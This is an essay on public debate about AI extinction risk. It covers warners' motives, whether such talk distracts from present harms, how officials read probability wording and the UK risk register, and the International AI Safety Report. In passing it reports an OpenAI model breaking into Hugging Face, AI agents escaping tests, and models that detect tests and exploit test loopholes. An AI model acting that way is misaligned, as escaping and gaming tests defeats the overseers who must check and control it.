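Proving that the people who warn about AI are sincere doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, then becomes certain that the worried laboratory staff mean what they say. How far the 5% should rise depends on how much more likely the staff would be to believe in the danger if it were real than if it weren't. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so many would believe in the danger either way. If 60% would believe in it when it was real and 40% when it wasn't, the evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the 5% becomes about 7%.

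Motive matters most when the listener has to take the speaker's word. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's honesty to know that it happened. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research is different because Anthropic could cut parts of the evidence, so it makes sense to ask what Anthropic would like people to think.

### Critics and donors

People who dismiss the risk have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Ng runs a fund that builds them, and Huang sells the chips they need. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president on AI. Sacks, who had ethics waivers from the government, denied that he was profiting from the job. Sceptical academics such as Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor have much less at stake, mainly book sales.

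Bayes' rule applies to reassurances as well as warnings. A chip seller would say AI is safe whether or not they believed it, so Huang's reassurance provides about as little evidence as a company head's signature on a warning. A safety researcher giving up a well-paid job because they had decided the danger was small would be much stronger evidence.

Andreessen wrote that a Baptist who draws a salary or a grant for spreading panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too. The Daily Wire also points to funding. It quotes the researcher Parker Thayer, who noticed that officers of three advocacy groups reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. All three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic. He gave more than $2.5 million to Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, $516,000 to Encode and $2 million to the AI Policy Institute.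 The Daily Wire concludes that Coxon acted together with interests tied to Anthropic.

The grants are real, but people who work on the same issue also repost each other quickly without coordinating. If Tallinn were paying for advocacy to benefit Anthropic, his grantees would probably support the laws Anthropic asks for. But when the draft bill leaked a month later, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said it made him "viscerally angry". Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and a pause would probably have lowered the value of his investment.

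Donors also pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for other fellows who advised senators on AI, through a grant programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

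The companies have the more obvious financial interest, but either kind of donor can skew the advice a senator hears even if every fellow is honest. A foundation that worries about extinction will tend to choose fellows who worry about it, and a company will tend to support fellows who don't. The opinions of five advisers are weaker evidence if one donor chose all five for their views. Senators can publish who pays their advisers and get some advice from people neither side pays.

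## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

A senator whose advisers are all honest still has only so many hours in a week. Many critics of extinction warnings think officials and the public are spending that time on a speculative danger while AI is already hurting people. This distraction argument has four premises:

1. Attention is limited. The public, journalists, funders and legislators can deal with only so much at once.
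2. Talk of extinction uses up some of that attention.
3. Present harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and biased hiring software, get less attention as a result.
4. Present harms deserve the attention more.

The best-known version of this argument is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful AI makes countries race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that company executives and technologists were dominating the debate and excluding others. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

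Critics made the argument again after the warnings of September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found it suspicious that company heads called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball wants urgent laws on fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright and deepfakes. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that claims like theirs can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

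Ball also thinks the language of the warnings hides who is responsible. Many reports said the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Readers picturing a rogue machine may not ask why the company's security was so poor. But anyone who fears losing control of AI should want to know the answer too, so this is a reason to report such incidents better rather than to discuss them less.

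### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the headlines consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

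Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

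| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
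| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harm also rose, though only one increase was statistically significant. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, a result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and shouldn't be ignored. But when Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question in their larger June experiment, they found a small rise. Based on the unadjusted P value, the June data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

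Participants in June also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were thinking of human extinction, so the impact ratings may not be a very good measure.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards. Months of news coverage might have a different effect. Rating scales also let people rate every risk as worrying, whereas a committee that spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend the same hour on fraud. The first two experiments did ask participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the study as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It leaves open whether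 talk of extinction affects funding, regulators or the choice of experts, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Worry and attention

Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry". The hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and later studies found that the 2008 recession had reduced concern about climate change.

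Covid was a much harder test, because a frightening new threat took over the news almost at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Three of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was showed no significant change, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Concern barely changed even though the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

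Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in data from the United States, Italy and China. As Covid took up more of people's attention, climate change got less, but worry about climate change did not fall. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, with little evidence for a finite pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate did fall during Covid or armed conflicts.

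Hoes and Gilardi's ratings measure something closer to worry than to attention, so their result is roughly what we would expect from the Covid research. Talk of extinction could still be crowding other subjects out of newspapers and committee meetings.

But attention to one threat doesn't always come at the expense of another. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the Covid research, included 82,000 news articles. When Covid got more coverage, climate change and terrorism got less, but unemployment and the economy got more, presumably because the pandemic was making both worse. Extinction warnings and deepfakes both concern AI, so a journalist or legislator who becomes interested in one may go on to the other. Talk of extinction by AI might therefore take more attention from unrelated problems, such as malaria,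 than from deepfakes.

### News, grants and researchers

Extinction has had a fairly small share of the news about AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described negative effects of AI. About 7% mentioned existential risks, while 51% mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 33% mentioned legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. One article could count in several categories. A language model did most of the sorting, and in a sample the researchers checked, it put about 15% of the items in a plainly wrong category.

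These figures make it unlikely that coverage of extinction pushed most other harms out of the news. But an average over nearly three years may not show a few weeks when it did, and it gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside. Environmental damage appeared in under 2% of the articles, which fits Lennard's complaint that people overlook data centres. If another AI story was taking space from data centres in those years, it was more likely to be about jobs or deepfakes than extinction, because stories about those two topics were much more common.

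*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on a check that Erich Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, looked for signs that present harms had lost out after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, and found few. People searched Google for most of the prominent critics of present harms, and for their organizations, about as often as before or more often. In his statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

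The funding Grunewald could trace had not stopped either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a grant worth about $114,000 a year, and in August 2023 it gave one worth about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

Grunewald himself called each piece of this evidence weak. Interest in almost every AI topic grew after ChatGPT's release, so present harms could have gained attention, but less than they would have without the extinction warnings. A few months is also too short for most funders to change what they fund.

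Researchers don't seem to have lost interest in present harms. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of surveyed AI researchers named out-of-control AI threatening humanity as their biggest worry. AI Impacts' 2023 survey found greater concern, but the two results are compatible because people can take a danger seriously without it being their main worry.

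The way AI safety is defined could still draw funding away from work on present harms, and an experiment with headlines wouldn't detect this. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to defining the field so that it covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems. If a government sets up a safety institute with that definition, someone who studies biased medical software may be unable to get funding from it, even if everyone at the institute cares about bias.

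### Laws on children, fraud and bias

American states pass far more AI laws than Congress does, so they are a good place to check whether concern about extinction displaces action on present harms. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 new state laws on AI in 2025, up from 99 the year before. Of the 144, 67 restricted deepfakes. California and New York also passed their laws on catastrophic risk in 2025.

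In 2026 state legislators turned to regulating chatbots. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in 34 states. At least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category of AI legislation. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots. These laws commonly require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to protect children and to have a plan for users in crisis. Many also prohibit chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

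Only California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Two of these three states also have a law on companion chatbots, compared with ten of the other 47. If laws on the most powerful models displaced laws on present harms, as the distraction argument implies, we might expect the opposite pattern. Three states are too few to prove much, though, and a legislature that is keen to regulate AI will probably pass both kinds of law.

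States had passed 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to a New York University count cited in Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). The warnings of September 2026 came too late to have caused the drop. Pressure from Washington is a likelier cause. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, published in June 2026, reports that President Trump had warned states about six months earlier not to regulate AI. Most states finish their sessions by July, so we won't know until 2027 whether the September warnings displaced any state legislation.

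The number of laws passed doesn't measure how strong they are. Few people oppose a ban on sexual deepfakes, but a rule against biased hiring software imposes costs on thousands of employers. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI, then postponed it the next year after businesses complained that it would be expensive and hard to follow. People at risk from biased software had to wait for protection, but the stated reasons for the delay had nothing to do with extinction. The same was true of the European Commission's proposed delay to its rules for high-risk AI.

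The critics' best example is probably the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organizers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That division of labour is defensible, but it only works if somebody does handle those problems. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered fraud, bias, privacy and jobs alongside catastrophic risks.

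Narayanan, who rejects the extinction probabilities, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong about the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the evidence since 2023 also counted against the idea that such talk had distracted policymakers. People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's campaigns, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

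### Other reasons present harms get neglected

Even where present harms get too little attention, extinction warnings may not be the reason. Swoboda and colleagues analyse the version of the argument in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence over policy, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

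Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", and they find the causal claims particularly weak. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long had great influence over policy, and they usually got it while playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic risk.

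They concede some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, might do little to prevent a loss of control, so a developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between the two. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter asking for a pause. Much of their evidence consists of single cases. The California example shows that a governor can deal with deepfakes during an argument about catastrophic risk, but other governors may not.

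Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, suggests that the promise of AI's benefits, rather than talk of extinction, draws attention from present harms. In 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, she found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must develop it in keeping with American values and stay ahead. She argues that the promised benefits made present harms seem worth accepting.

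Altman told the senators that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Even Stuart Russell, who has warned about extinction for years, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach was looking for ideas about progress and the public interest, so her study doesn't compare the effects of promises and warnings. But it suggests that someone who wants the Senate to act on fraud should worry at least as much about witnesses who promise benefits as about those who warn of extinction.

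### When a shift in attention is a mistake

Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI each year, and after a warning about extinction it moves one of them from fraud to loss of control. The warning has drawn attention from a present harm, but whether the committee made a mistake depends on what each hearing could achieve. If it had planned six hearings on fraud and none on loss of control, the change might be sensible even for a senator who thinks fraud is the bigger problem. If the chance of losing control is one in a billion, or no law could reduce it, the new hearing is a waste of time even if it displaces nothing.

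The fourth premise of the distraction argument, that present harms deserve the attention more, therefore depends on how likely extinction is and what governments can do about it. Nature's editors contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", which assumes the point in dispute. Someone who agrees with Hubinger that the chance is above 10% will want extinction to get more attention, and evidence that the subject takes time from others won't change their mind. Likewise, evidence that the warnings don't distract anybody would not show that they are justified.

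Present harms have a strong claim on officials' time because the victims already exist, so officials can count them and find out whether a law helped. They can't check a law meant to prevent extinction in this way. This is a good reason to keep working on fraud and child safety, but it doesn't make the danger of extinction any smaller.

Some measures help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Outside testing and compulsory incident reports are plausible examples, because an inspector who can find out why a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide has some of the powers needed to investigate an escaped AI agent. Other measures help with only one of these problems. Telling children that they are talking to a machine won't stop an AI system from copying itself,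 and protecting a model from theft won't help someone who was refused a loan by biased software.

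## How officials read probabilities and worst cases

Officials need an estimate of how likely extinction is before they can weigh it against fraud or child safety. Analysts, advisers and press officers each reword that estimate, and it can change a great deal without anyone lying. In the 1976 swine flu scare, guesses of 2% and 20% were restated as a certainty within days.

### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

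In March 1951 American intelligence officials reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), one had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest something in between.

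Ten years later a similar phrase reached President Kennedy. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, who led the review, later said he had meant about 30%. That April Castro's forces defeated some 1,400 exiles at the Bay of Pigs within three days. Kennedy had also made the CIA change the landing site and cancelled some of the air strikes, so the wording was only part of the trouble. But if he had read "30%", he would at least have known that the reviewers thought the plan would probably fail.

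Kent wanted analysts to use a few fixed phrases for odds. He first assigned odds to eleven phrases, decided that nobody could judge so finely, and cut them to five. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. Colleagues he called "poets" thought this gave language a bogus precision, and the scheme never became official. Wark surveyed analysts for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they mostly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

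Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he forbade analysts from putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. He intended the word alone to prompt officials to make contingency plans, and warned that it would lose this effect if analysts used it too often. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI could still call it possible in Kent's sense, which would be a reason to prepare.

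### What readers do with a scale

Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies have since adopted scales much like Kent's, but the scales don't match. A 10% chance is "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale, "very unlikely" on the US intelligence scale of 2015, and "highly unlikely" on the British one. On the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, 10% is on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

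The IPCC publishes a scale defining its probability terms, but readers don't always follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. In 2014 they published a larger version with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers generally gave figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, placing "very likely" below its defined minimum of 90% and "very unlikely" above its defined maximum of 10%. They understood the terms better when the numbers appeared next to them in the sentence.

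The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who use a scale every week may do better. If officials make the same mistake, though, an adviser who writes that extinction is "very unlikely", meaning 2%, may leave a minister thinking of 20%. The experiments suggest that calm descriptions of small probabilities lead readers to overestimate the risk, whereas many people who issue warnings worry that calm language makes officials complacent.

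### Do numbers change decisions?

Replacing the words with numbers would remove this ambiguity. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes the usual objection from foreign policy analysts, that world politics is too complex for anyone to assess uncertainty with meaningful precision. Some analysts also fear that a percentage would look scientific and make leaders too ready to act on a guess.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested that fear on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and on 1,458 members of the public. Participants read proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the odds in words from the official US scale, and others saw them as percentages. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

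The percentages lowered the public's support for action by 0.45 points. Among 199 officials at Air University, who read only about a hostage rescue with middling odds, average support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 208 officials at the National War College, who judged three kinds of proposal, support fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance. The only clear effect there was a 0.92-point fall for the same hostage rescue. The study is therefore good evidence that percentages don't make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that they make officials cautious, because officials were clearly more cautious in only one scenario.

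It is also unclear what "cautious" would mean for AI. A minister who reads "10%" might become warier of letting companies continue or of passing an expensive law to stop them, depending on which seems riskier. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected site was 50%, 65% or 80%, and people may react differently to 10%, let alone to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues had people estimate probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from a list of phrases, and the effect was largest among the worst judges. This overconfidence may be fairly easy to correct. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) finds that two minutes of training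 significantly improved their judgements.

A percentage also doesn't convey how much evidence is behind it. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. An insurer with a million records and an adviser who is guessing can both say 5%. The right decision may be the same in both cases if an official has to decide today and can't learn any more, but it differs if the decision can wait, because next month's evidence could easily move the adviser's 5% to 1% or 15% and will hardly change the insurer's. It is therefore worth paying more for research and reversible measures when the number is a guess.

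Axios makes a similar point about p(doom). Researchers inside a lab may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but people outside tend to hear a safety alarm. A researcher who means "I can't rule this out, and it wouldn't astonish me" could say so along with the number.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government has an official format for presenting grave but unlikely events. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, is meant for people who plan for emergencies. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks.

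For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after planners exclude "highly unlikely extremes". They estimate the chance that this scenario happens at least once, within two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks and within five years for everything else. They also score its impact from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of harm. Panels of outside experts then challenge the results. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. It gets the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years.

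The numerical bands have stayed the same since 2023, but the words attached to them differ. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) matched the words to the scale that British intelligence analysts use. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a county's version of the register, uses its own labels.

| Score | Likelihood | Label in the 2025 register | Label in Staffordshire |
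|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Remote chance | Very low |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance | Low |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance | Medium |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely | High |
| 5 | over 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" | Very high |

The guide to the 2026 register also describes the pandemic's 5–25% as "High". The government has therefore called this band first "highly unlikely" and later "high", and readers have adopted whichever label they saw. In Professional Security, a cyber-security executive noted that the government defined the 2023 register's 5–25% chance of a serious cyber attack as "highly unlikely", which he thought was in some respects "a sign of progress". BCI, a professional body for continuity planners, told readers in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that a pandemic had "a high likelihood of occurring".

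A 10% chance can reasonably be called high or low. It is high compared with other national disasters and low compared with most things people plan for. The 2025 register explains that its top band starts at only 25% because all the risks the register covers are fairly unlikely. But a minister who sees only the word "high" or "low" can't tell which comparison it is based on.

People also mistake worst-case scenarios for forecasts. In July 2009 England's chief medical officer published planning figures for H1N1 influenza that ranged from 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in Britain. The higher figure was what hospitals and mortuaries should be ready for, and nobody had said it was the likely outcome, but newspapers put it in their headlines. By the following spring the virus had killed 457 people, and the 65,000 figure made the officials look like alarmists.

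### AI in the register

The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its *Chronic risks analysis* assesses 26 such risks by a different method. AI still affects the register indirectly, because officials have to consider how it changes acute risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier.

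In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) didn't promise that it would. He pointed to AI's classification as a chronic risk and said that the science and technology department's separate AI risk register included loss of control. The guide published that July doesn't mention loss of control among the new or most significant risks.

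"Chronic" suits job losses or a slow decline in people's skills better than it suits the danger Christiano describes, which could develop within months. The government has also begun to describe AI in terms that sound like an acute risk. In 2023, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gave misinformation and lost competitiveness as examples of what AI might do. The Cabinet Office's October 2026 press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, names "AI loss of control risk" and says that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

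Ministers have described the danger to Parliament without giving odds. On 7 September 2026 Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told MPs about the summer's escapes by AI agents in *Artificial intelligence update*. He warned that if AI's abilities outpace the means of controlling it, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". He also said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. On the intelligence scale "almost certain" means at least 95%, though Narayan may not have been using it that way. "Could" is not on the scale. He had good reason to be surer about incidents that investigators had already examined than about future ones, but an MP who read the statement would have learned the odds only for the reassurance, not for the warning.

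### Putting 10% into the register

We can work out where an extinction estimate would fall if the register had an entry for it. Take a 10% chance over ten years, roughly what Hubinger said, and assume that the danger is the same every year. If the chance over T years is P, then the chance over t years is

1 − (1 − P)<sup>t/T</sup>

If P is 10% and T is ten years, the chance is about 1.05% in any one year (1 − 0.9<sup>0.1</sup>) and about 5.1% over five years (1 − 0.9<sup>0.5</sup>). The five-year figure gives a likelihood score of 4, the same as a pandemic, and the impact score would be 5.

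The score depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous AI is. An estimate of 9.7% over the decade comes to just under 5% over five years and scores 3, though nobody can tell a 9.7% belief from a 10% one. The risk's classification matters more. If the 10% described terrorists using AI to build a weapon, it would count as a malicious risk, which the register covers over two years. The chance would then be about 2.1%, which also scores 3.

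Other people's estimates give very different scores:

| Estimate | Over five years, at a constant rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 15% in three years | 24% | 4 |
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | 5.1% | 4 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% by 2100 | just under 0.2% | 1 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | 1 |

The four estimates don't all cover exactly the same outcome, and the constant rate is a strong assumption. Christiano doesn't make it. He put the risk over the next year at 4%, which would come to 11.5% over three years at a constant rate, so his three-year figure of 15% means he expects the danger to grow. The assumption is weakest for the tournament figures. A forecaster who thinks most of the danger before 2100 falls in the 2030s would give a five-year figure well below 0.2% in 2022 and well above it in 2032.

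A planner still has to put one dot on the chart. Averaging Hubinger's 5.1% and the superforecasters' 0.02% gives about 2.6%, a score of 3, which neither Hubinger nor the superforecasters would choose. To show uncertainty, the register's 2023 method gives each score a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence, and the page on each risk shows lines extending from the dot. But a long line could mean either that everyone agrees the evidence is thin or that two groups confidently disagree. Officials should respond differently in the two cases, because more research is more likely to help in the first.

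The impact scale has the opposite problem, because its top score has no upper limit. In the 2023 register, any event that would kill more than 1,000 people got a 5 for fatalities, the highest score. A dam collapse that killed 2,000 people would therefore score the same as human extinction, although extinction would kill more than four million times as many.

Extinction might be left out of the register even if officials took the estimates seriously, because planners exclude extremes when they write a worst case. An entry on loss of control would more likely describe AI agents disabling hospital computers for a week. That is sensible for a document that tells emergency services what to prepare for, since nobody would be left to respond to extinction. Only prevention would help, and decisions about prevention are mostly made elsewhere. A minister who treats the register as a complete list of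 serious risks would therefore overlook extinction.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also have an assessment that deals only with AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the work, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the experts had the final say over the text.

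The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single probability of catastrophe. It distinguishes risks that have already caused documented harm from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe, and describes the evidence for each. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, the report found that current systems lack the abilities to pose the full danger of loss of control but are improving in relevant ways. It also found that models are getting better at telling a test from real use, and that some exploit loopholes in tests. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

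The report calls the officials' predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives. A careful study of how a model behaves in hospitals might take two years, and by then the hospitals will be using a different model. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* says that perfect evidence may never come in time, but that acting without enough evidence is also risky. This is a fair description of the problem, but it applies equally to a one-in-ten danger and a one-in-a-million danger.

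P(doom) has nearly the opposite faults, as it gives a number but often lacks definitions or evidence. The report is the better of the two to give a minister, because it is harder to misquote and the minister can learn from it what might go wrong and what to watch for.

Leaving out the number makes the assessment harder to update, though. The report appeared in February 2026, and that summer AI agents escaped from several tests. Officials wondering how much this should change the assessment had no figure to revise, whereas somebody who had said 5% in February could have been asked in September whether it was still 5%. Officials can't avoid estimating the odds, either. Narayan's statement mentions £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents with AI agents. Choosing that sum rather than £10 million or £10 billion requires some view of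 the odds, even if nobody writes it down.

The experts could instead publish the spread of their own estimates for a stated outcome and date, next to the evidence. The 2022 tournament did something like this, and an official can learn much more from the wide split among its AI experts than from their median. However, newspapers might print only the highest estimate, as they did in 2009 with the figure of 65,000 deaths.

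## What frightening messages do to an audience

An official can understand and believe a 10% risk estimate and still do nothing. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns on subjects such as smoking and vaccination. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger to change people's behaviour.

### Judging the threat, then the remedy

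The psychologist Kim Witte proposed the best-known model of fear appeals in 1992. In her model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think both are true will act to reduce the danger. The rest try to reduce their fear instead. They might stop thinking about the subject, decide that the messenger is exaggerating, or conclude that nobody can do anything.

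We can't use this model to dismiss critics of AI warnings, because someone who calls a warning exaggerated may be right rather than defending themselves against fear.

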